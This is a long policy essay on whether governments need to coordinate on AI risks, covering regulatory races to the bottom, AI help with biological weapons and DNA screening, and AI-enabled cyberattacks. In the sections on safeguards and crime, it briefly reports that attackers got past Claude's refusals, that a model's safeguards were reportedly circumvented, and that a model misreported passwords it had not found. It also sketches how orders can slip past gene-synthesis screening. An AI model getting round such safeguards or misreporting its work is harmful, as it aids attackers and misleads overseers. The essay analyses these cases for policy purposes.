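In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules one after another to attract or keep business, until all of them have weaker rules than they would like. Governments have long competed over company taxes in much the same way. The United Nations University warns that such a race could happen with AI because international frameworks, national laws and industry standards often develop separately and fit together badly.

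Whether countries drop safety rules to attract business depends on how easily companies can move. Suppose a safety rule is worth 2 to each of two countries, and a country that drops the rule while its neighbour keeps it takes business worth 3 from the neighbour. If both keep the rule, each gets 2. If only one drops it, that country gets 3 and the other gets minus 1, which is the rule's value of 2 less the 3 in lost business. If both drop it, no business moves and each gets 0. Each country is better off dropping the rule whatever its neighbour does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 2. But if the business that moves is worth only 1, each country is better off keeping the rule whatever its neighbour does, so both keep it without an agreement.

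AI companies say that strict rules in one country would drive a lot of business elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises cutting safety rules to stay competitive, reports OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage would drive development to places with minimal oversight. In a British consultation on copyright, OpenAI wrote that companies make strategic decisions about where to train their models. Others in the industry predict that founders will leave for the United States or Dubai. All of them would benefit from lighter rules, so their warnings are weak evidence of what they would do. The paper also calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth, which would leave companies with fewer lightly regulated places to move to.

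There is better reason to think that companies choose not to develop AI in regions with stricter rules. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them, calls this "regulatory flight". Some companies don't want the extra duties that come with the EU AI Act's high-risk category, and others are put off by uncertainty about what new rules mean.

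If a company decides not to offer its hiring software in Europe, Europeans lose any benefits of the software but also avoid the harm. If the company trains a model outside Europe that is good at breaking into computers, the model can still be used against Europeans. Only the second case gives Europe a reason to seek other countries' help.

A government can also apply its rules to everything sold in its market, wherever the company is based, as the EU does under the AI Act. A company can't escape such rules by moving its laboratory unless it also gives up its customers in that market. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* describes a possible "London Effect", through which a well-designed British law could influence companies abroad without Britain claiming authority over them. A company may find it cheaper to follow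 one strict rule everywhere than to maintain two versions of a product. This approach works less well for countries with small markets and for open-weight models.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted broad bills with mandatory duties, while places with more developed AI industries preferred voluntary approaches. This is some indirect evidence that governments may avoid strict rules for fear of driving AI companies away. It could also mean that large industries lobby more effectively, or that strict rules do little economic harm in a country with few AI companies. The study does not establish whether a strong industry causes weaker rules.

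Warnings that the leading developers will move their research abroad are much easier to find than cases in which they have done so to escape safety rules. But the fear that they will move can be enough to cause a race to the bottom, because a government that wrongly believes its companies are about to leave has the same reason to weaken its rules as one that is right. An agreement between the main AI countries could help by removing that fear, even if few companies would ever have left.

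### What coordination costs

A government that joins a binding agreement loses some of its freedom to set the rules its own citizens want. Blomquist and colleagues report that states are particularly reluctant to accept decisions by bodies above them. Poorer countries also worry that safety requirements will delay their access to useful technology. A similar worry in climate negotiations led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but not the same ones. A similar principle would suit AI, since most countries had little part in building the most advanced models. It would also address another concern, that the leading companies and states may feel less responsible if AI safety becomes everyone's responsibility.

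Coordination can also end useful policy experiments. According to the mapping study, South Korea's framework law differs as much from the voluntary tools of Japan and Singapore as either approach does from the European Union's. If Singapore's tools turned out to protect people as well as South Korea's law, other governments could choose the cheaper option. A treaty that imposed one approach now would prevent this comparison, and treaties are harder to repeal than laws. But governments learn little from such experiments unless someone measures the results, and the UN's scientific panel found that governments rarely do.

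Countries can avoid part of this loss by making their rules compatible rather than identical. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) argues that different institutions can achieve similar outcomes. To reduce bias, for example, the EU uses legal duties, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN relies on voluntary standards and notices to users. In 2024, leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, promised to make their approaches more compatible while accepting that they would differ, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recounts. Whether outcomes are similar needs checking case by case, since telling job applicants that software is judging them does not make the software fair.

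Leaving every country to write its own rules also causes problems. *Position* notes that one country may classify a system as low-risk and another as high-risk, so that its maker has to repeat assessments and may not know which rules apply. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) adds that incompatible rules can weaken governance as well as raise the cost of compliance. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments face a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. If a country readily accepts products approved elsewhere, companies are encouraged to seek approval wherever it is easiest, but if it insists on its own tests, it adds to the fragmentation. Lancieri expects this trade-off to lead countries with similar interests to form clubs, but thinks that conflicting interests and high stakes will also push countries towards isolation.

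Negotiation is slow and AI changes quickly, so governments may sign a treaty about models that nobody uses any more. Blomquist and colleagues observe that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with local or national rules and became international later. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, for example, led to improvements in the United States before it contributed to standards elsewhere. They see this as a reason to start with national measures, but they also expect safeguards to be much harder to add once a powerful system is in use. Sharing safety methods also carries a risk, because a tool for understanding a model may help a rival build a better one.

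An agreement may also fail after everyone has paid these costs. Barrett called none of the six attempts at cooperation in his chapter an unqualified success, and thought the greatest achievements so far, such as ending smallpox and protecting the ozone layer, had been relatively easy. In the ten-country example, if an agreement has a one-in-three chance of bringing in all ten countries and otherwise achieves nothing, each country's expected gain falls from 7 to about 2.3. That gain alone has to cover the cost of negotiating, unless a lower risk of AI takeover adds to the benefit.

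### The test

For any particular AI harm, a government can ask:

1. Do the countries concerned want roughly the same outcome? If they don't, a global agreement will probably fail or be too vague to matter, though a smaller group may still agree.
2. Would a country that acted alone gain more than it paid? If so, it should act without waiting for the others.
3. If not, does safety depend on one country's best effort, the total effort of many, the weakest link, mutual restraint or a common standard?
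4. Could the people or companies causing the harm avoid the rules by moving, and would rules on everything sold in the country stop them?
5. Do any of the countries whose help is essential lack the means to provide it?
6. Allowing for the chance of failure, is the expected benefit larger than the cost in lost freedom, lost experiments, shared secrets and delay?

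## Does the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons call for coordination?

The case for new international cooperation is mainly about biological weapons. Governments largely share an interest in preventing attacks with engineered diseases, because a contagious outbreak that starts in one country can kill people in any other, including the attacker's own. A chemical weapon mostly kills people near the place where it is released, because a poison does not reproduce, so that country's own police and laws can do more to prevent the attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also provides for inspections, which the older treaty on biological weapons does not.

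### How much AI helps an attacker

An attacker has to choose or design a pathogen, get the materials, make the pathogen in a laboratory and release it so that it infects people. AI mostly helps with the parts someone can do at a computer, such as finding and explaining research, planning experiments, working out why one failed and designing genetic sequences. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) reports that in August 2026 US researchers used AI to design new viruses, though these attack only bacteria. The other parts still take equipment, supplies and skills that people learn by doing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

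Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

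Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but even that difference could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

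Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the central tasks, a trial this size would have missed it nearly two times in three. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. So mid-2025 models probably did not turn ordinary beginners into capable virologists, but they may well have helped somewhat. The result is weak evidence about trained biologists, and weaker still about the models of late 2026. It also doesn't show that the few who succeeded could have managed a whole project alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

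Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that the novices' success rate would be 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both the novices' success and how much AI would help, which is a small reason to discount expert estimates of this danger, including the Delphi panel's.

The results are different for work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a 2026 study in which novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. According to the review, people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

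### What the developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for the risk that a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose skill limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about a later version, Claude Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

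In November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence. Participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific task with the model's help, in one case on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for results produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

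These are a company's judgments of its own product, against a threshold it sets itself. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though the new wording seems harder to meet. Other developers report different kinds of results. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta claimed its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons. A refusal rate measures safeguards, so a government can't compare it with a judgment about ability. Common definitions and tests would help, and they would restrict governments very little.

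### Safeguards in models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which researchers had used its models for biology that might have aided weapons development, and it banned accounts. The research was dual-use, meaning it also had peaceful uses, so some of the researchers may have been innocent. Unlike the untrained beginners in the trial, they had training. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) states that the company shared what it learned with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", so Anthropic decides what to share.

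Refusals are imperfect. If a model answered a random 2% of dangerous requests, someone who asked 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real refusals are not this random, but the hackers in Mexico got past Claude's refusals in only 40 minutes.

Strict safeguards also hinder honest scientists. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company now offers one underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for access to Mythos. A treaty that fixed the exact rules for refusals would have been out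 of date within months.

Model safeguards protect people only as well as the weakest ones among the few countries able to produce advanced models. The United States has reason to require safeguards even if other countries don't, since Americans are among the likely victims of an attack. But a rule for American models alone protects people only until a comparable model without safeguards appears elsewhere, which may take just months. Open-weight models shorten that delay because users can remove the safeguards. For lasting protection, the United States would need China and a handful of other countries to adopt similar rules.

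### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it. To screen an order, the company compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Screening works whether the customer learned what to order from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

Most DNA synthesis screening is voluntary. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop safeguards. No country has enacted a law that requires companies to screen orders or check customers, according to *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on an online forum. The United States had a framework, but an executive order paused it in May 2025 and nothing has replaced it. California's requirement covers only one of its state university systems. A bill before Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization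 and Innovation Act of 2026, would make screening of both orders and customers mandatory, and a Californian bill would do the same within that state, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

A dangerous order can get past the voluntary system in several ways. Some companies don't check orders. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group, when testers ordered fragments of dangerous viruses, several American companies were willing to send them to home addresses without asking questions. A buyer can also go to a supplier in another country. Laboratories can make DNA themselves on benchtop machines, in which case there may be no order to screen. Lists of known dangers also miss some threats. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that in 2017 scientists rebuilt horsepox,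 a relative of smallpox that doesn't harm people, from DNA they had bought legally, and the consortium raised no alarm. AI makes this problem worse because it can redesign a sequence to look unfamiliar but remain dangerous.

Companies that screen DNA orders bear a cost that their careless competitors avoid. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* warns that this disadvantage will grow as DNA gets cheaper, because screening will take up a larger share of companies' costs. This is another race to the bottom, but an unusually mild one. Free screening tools exist, and many companies want the government to make screening compulsory, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). Industries rarely ask for regulation, but this one presumably does because the companies that already screen would lose nothing by it.

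One country could fix much of this problem alone. IFP puts the American share of the market at roughly 40%, and Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* puts it at 55%. Even at 55%, an American screening law would miss nearly half the supply, and a determined attacker needs only one seller. The law would still help, because many attackers would not know which foreign companies to try, and each extra step gives them another chance to make a mistake. The United States should pass such a law without waiting for a treaty, then press the other countries that sell DNA or the machines that make it to do the same.

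### Control the materials or the models?

The trial's results support a sceptical argument that governments should control the physical steps and leave AI models unregulated. If beginners with unrestricted models still fail in the laboratory, their main obstacles are skill and materials. Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and AI does not change either problem.

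The first half of that claim doesn't fit the results of the trial, in which about 94% of beginners failed even a simplified version of the work. The second half is stronger, but Lewis counts only two uses of such weapons, in a salad bar and a subway car, and leaves out Japan's attacks on Chinese cities in the Second World War and the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. Fear of infecting their own side may deter governments but will not deter people who expect to die anyway.

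Relying on physical controls is also difficult because no law requires the most important one, the screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* describes synthesis as a point in the supply chain where a bad actor could do outsized harm. Its signatories include people who build AI and who disagree widely about AI policy. AI could also weaken the other physical barriers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists AI-run automated laboratories among the concerns, and the skill the novices lacked would matter less if a machine did the pipetting.

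The sceptics are probably right to put screening ahead of model safeguards, because screening is worth its modest cost even if AI gives attackers no help, while the value of model safeguards depends on how much help the models would otherwise give. But model safeguards matter most against trained biologists who already have a laboratory and lack some specialised knowledge, and the trial did not study this group.

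### Detecting outbreaks and making vaccines

Some defences work after a pathogen is released, whoever made it. One is disease surveillance, which means looking for unusual infections in clinics, laboratories and sewage. It depends partly on countries' total effort, since each country's data improves the general picture. At the start of an outbreak it becomes a weakest-link problem, because a disease can spread unseen for weeks if it begins where nobody is testing. Many poor countries can't afford good surveillance, so richer ones have a selfish reason to pay for it. Countries also need to know that they won't suffer badly for reporting an outbreak. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in 2021, other governments responded with travel bans, which gave countries a reason not to report future discoveries.

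Vaccines come closest to a defence that one country can provide for everyone. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and companies elsewhere began designing vaccines within days. A country gains enough from vaccine research to pay for it alone, and the knowledge can protect everyone. But protecting everyone also requires making and distributing billions of doses, and richer countries bought up most of the early supply at the expense of poorer ones. A government that doubts anyone will ever agree on limits for AI can still spend money on both of these defences, which would also help against natural pandemics.

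### The Biological Weapons Convention

The main treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has been in force since 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no means of verification. Negotiators began work on a binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

Part of the difficulty is that the same equipment can make medicines and weapons. Lewis notes that earlier efforts even considered restricting breweries. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, states also resist inspections because weapons research can look just like legitimate research, visitors might see commercial secrets, and staff can clean up a laboratory quickly.

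AI might allow some remote checking by looking for inconsistencies between countries' declarations and publications, trade records and other open information in many languages. SIPRI reports that in 2025 the United States encouraged other countries to join an AI verification initiative under US leadership. SIPRI's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) also considers AI for monitoring laboratories and handling export licences. But remote evidence can mislead. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons.

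Even perfect verification of states would miss much of the risk from AI, because a few people working in a rented laboratory would not appear in any government's declaration. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges its members to ban biological weapons at home, so they could jointly decide that each of them should require DNA screening. That would probably do more against such a group than inspections of national laboratories.

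The members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. It decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives a day-by-day account of the group's August 2026 meeting. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, cited AI-designed viruses as a reason for urgency. By the end of the month, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. They still disagreed about trade restrictions, the role of consensus in any new bodies, and whether verification arrangements could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the last of these.

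The draft would create a mechanism for scientific advice, which would report every year, and another for cooperation and assistance. Annual advice would suit AI better than the present conferences every five years. The draft would only set up another group to continue discussing verification, so even adopting it in full would not bring inspections.

Lewis thinks that any agreement on AI and biological weapons needs a shared sense of danger, which China and Russia do not seem to have, and that each additional participant makes agreement harder. This is a good objection to negotiating detailed AI rules among all the treaty's members, but a weaker one to a deal among the few countries that build advanced models or sell most of the world's synthetic DNA.

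The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and biotechnology are making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had said in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Meyer wants decisions that the 2027 review conference can put into effect at once, since the following one is not due until 2032.

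## Do AI-enabled cyberattacks call for coordination?

Each country can do most of the work of defending its computers alone, because each organisation has to secure its own systems and keep its own backups. But countries run much of the same software, so a single flaw can expose hospitals in France and banks in India on the same day. Governments therefore have reason to cooperate on shared software and the AI models that find flaws in it.

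### Finding, exploiting and patching flaws

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. To stop the attack, the program's maker has to write a patch that corrects the mistake, and everyone who uses the program has to install the patch.

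Defenders used to have time to fix a flaw before attackers could exploit it. Someone who finds a serious flaw usually tells the maker first, and often waits as long as 90 days before making it public. Attackers then needed skilled people and several weeks to build a working exploit. The most advanced AI models can reportedly cut those weeks to hours, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note from the ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. These models can also work out the flaw from its patch, so a patch helps attackers against anyone who installs it late.

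Installing every patch immediately is dangerous too, because a bad one can stop the systems it was meant to protect. The ESRB cites estimates that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

The ESRB also cites a British government test in which a model has to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the test on average, and the best models of spring 2026 completed all of it.

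A developer cannot easily remove a model's hacking ability without also losing useful abilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the hacking skill of its model Claude Mythos Preview to its general skill with software, since a model that understands complex programs can both find their flaws and fix them. The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term, because they need only one way in while defenders have to test and install patches everywhere, but it expects defenders to gain more over a longer period.

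In Barrett's classification of public goods, fixing a flaw in shared software is a best-effort problem, because one patch can serve every country. Each organisation is responsible for installing the patch, which would usually be worth doing even if no one else did.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and checking, reporting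 and patching them had become the slowest part of the work.

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

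The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI tools on it. Other users, however, reported fewer false alarms than with earlier models, which matters when a small team has to check every result.

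Epoch AI's findings suggest that organisations outside Glasswing were at less of a disadvantage than many governments feared, because they could still search their software for vulnerabilities with models that anyone could buy. The restriction probably mattered more for keeping a model that was good at writing exploits away from criminals. Anthropic expected this protection to last only 6 to 12 months, after which many other companies would have similar models and might release them without safeguards.

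### Who got access, and who could take it away

Anthropic at first chose mostly American organisations to receive access to its Mythos model. In mid-April it planned to give British banks access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Euro-area finance ministers demanded access after learning that no EU institution could see what the model was finding, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*.

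On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Most of the new partners supplied infrastructure or software to other countries, which would also benefit. But the named countries are mostly rich, and a private company decided which of the world's power and water systems to protect first.

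The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait longer. The parties were still negotiating terms in the spring, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Concern about that access was reasonable, since a list of the flaws in a government's computers would help anyone trying to break into them. The EU confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had OpenAI's latest models by then.

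During that wait, the US government showed that it could cut off everyone's access to a model. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. To comply, Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all its customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the danger, but officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

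The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to it. The department could reimpose the controls, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

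The United States' action can be defended, because no other government could have stopped the models so quickly, and if the safeguards had really failed, withdrawal would have protected foreigners as well as Americans. But foreign defenders also lost their tools without warning, and their governments had no evidence to judge whether the danger justified it. This loss was a direct cross-border externality, since Washington had no particular reason to consider the lost protection of a German power company. Washington could have informed allied cybersecurity agencies and arranged for trusted defenders abroad to keep their access without giving up much. Without such an arrangement, other governments have good reason to rely on more than one supplier.

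### Encryption that everyone uses

Encryption is an even clearer case of shared technology. The US agency NIST writes encryption standards that many other governments adopt so that their systems can work together securely. If someone breaks one of these standards, every country that uses it is exposed at once.

AI began to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, weeks before publishing it in July, and that they withdrew the proposal 17 hours after publication. Researchers had been free to try to break HAWK since 2022, and it had survived two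 rounds of expert review.

On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so making the problem larger slows the attack much less than cryptographers had hoped. Other results from the same model supported the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to the new methods. On 3 December, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it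 remained confident in its standards.

The response was quick because the work was public. Any government with competent mathematicians could check the proofs without having to trust Anthropic or Washington. The same week, however, American officials urged a faster switch to the new methods because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Keeping the discoveries secret may well have been right, since publishing an attack before people can defend against it would help criminals, but it leaves most governments to act on advice that they cannot check.

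A standard agreement on disclosure would help. It could specify who tells the designers of a broken encryption method, how long the designers have to respond, and when other countries' cybersecurity agencies find out. Countries also need to switch to new encryption at roughly the same time, because a bank that has switched may still have to use the old kind with a foreign partner that hasn't. Meanwhile, spies can record encrypted messages and store them until someone can decrypt them.

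### AI-assisted crime and the police

The Mexican breach was one of several documented cases. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand money for it. That November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded and the model sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* discussed such attacks largely as hypotheticals in 2025 and as real incidents in 2026.

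These cases show that AI helps criminals, but not how much crime it has added. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* reported at the end of August that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. This is mildly reassuring, although the strongest models had been available only to approved users for most of that time.

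One country's police can seldom investigate these crimes alone. In the Mexican case, American companies held the records of the attackers' requests. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has been in force since 2004, though Russia and China are not members. It lets police ask another member country to preserve such records before they are deleted, and requires each member to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day.

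Joint police operations can do serious damage to criminal groups. LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware groups, locked victims' data and demanded payment. In February 2024, police from ten countries seized servers belonging to the group, arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine, and recovered keys that helped victims unlock their data. LockBit opened a new website within a week, but it never recovered its former size. British and American authorities later named a Russian man as its leader, but Russia has not handed him over.

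Police cooperation disrupts criminals and helps victims even when the country sheltering the suspects doesn't take part, so it is worth expanding. AI strengthens the case somewhat, because an AI company in a third country may now hold evidence about an attack. But police cooperation won't deter someone who lives safely in an uncooperative state.

### How an attack could spread through banks

Banks depend on each other and on many of the same suppliers. If five banks used different software and each had an independent 1% chance of a serious outage in a given week, the chance of all five failing in the same week would be one in ten billion. If all five depended on one product with a 1% chance of failing that week, the chance would be one in a hundred.

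Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in software used by several banks and stop their payments. Banks elsewhere don't receive money they were expecting, so they quickly borrow or sell assets to meet their own obligations. Heavy selling pushes down prices, which hurts institutions that weren't attacked. If customers begin to doubt that their balances are correct, they may withdraw their savings, even from banks whose computers still work. The Record cites a British government scenario in which attackers overwrite financial data and restoring the systems takes years.

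Shared AI models also link banks to one another. If many banks use the same model to detect attacks, a weakness in the model or a sudden loss of access affects them all. June's export-control order briefly showed how a supplier can become unavailable.

In May, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, warned of such "correlated failures" in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026). It noted that poorer countries may be more exposed because attackers look for weak defences, and called for more information-sharing and help for these countries. A June paper for the IMF, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), added that private firms have too little incentive to manage the risk. A bank bears only part of the cost if its failure spreads,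 so regulators have to step in.

AI-enabled cyberattacks have started to prompt coordination in Europe. The European Central Bank gave large banks four months to submit plans for defending themselves against advanced AI attacks, according to Computerworld's *Advarsel til de største banker* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, went further in August. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, called for "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis", according to the board's summary (FSB, 2026). Bailey wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders", according to Roland's *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (2026).

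The board can advise financial authorities, but it does not regulate AI developers. It has proposed 12 practices for using AI in finance that firms can consider adopting, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. Its members could do more within their own field by running joint exercises that simulate the failure of a shared supplier, and by agreeing in advance which central bank would lend to whom. They have a strong interest in doing so, because no country can insulate its banks from a large foreign failure without giving up much of their cross-border business.

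### Open-weight models

Anthropic could restrict Mythos because it ran the model on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control permanently, but this also makes the model valuable for defence. A hospital can use it to search its own software without sending the code to a foreign company, and a poor country can adapt it without anyone's permission. No government can switch it off either, an argument for open models that became more persuasive after 12 June. Smaller models may already be able to do some of what Mythos does. Epoch AI notes a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

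A permanent ban on capable open-weight models would therefore seriously harm defenders. A delay is easier to justify. If every developer of the most advanced models tested them for hacking ability and held back the weights of the most dangerous ones for some months, software makers could use the time to find and patch the vulnerabilities those models would expose. As with safeguards against biological misuse, both the United States and China would have to take part.

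The delay would achieve little if patches didn't reach the people who need them. Many machines in hospitals and factories run old software that its makers no longer patch, and even a long delay won't help until the owners replace it. Each additional month also disadvantages honest users. Governments should base the length of any delay on evidence about how fast defenders are patching. They could collect this evidence together much more easily than they could enforce a ban.

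### National resilience and the flaws that states keep

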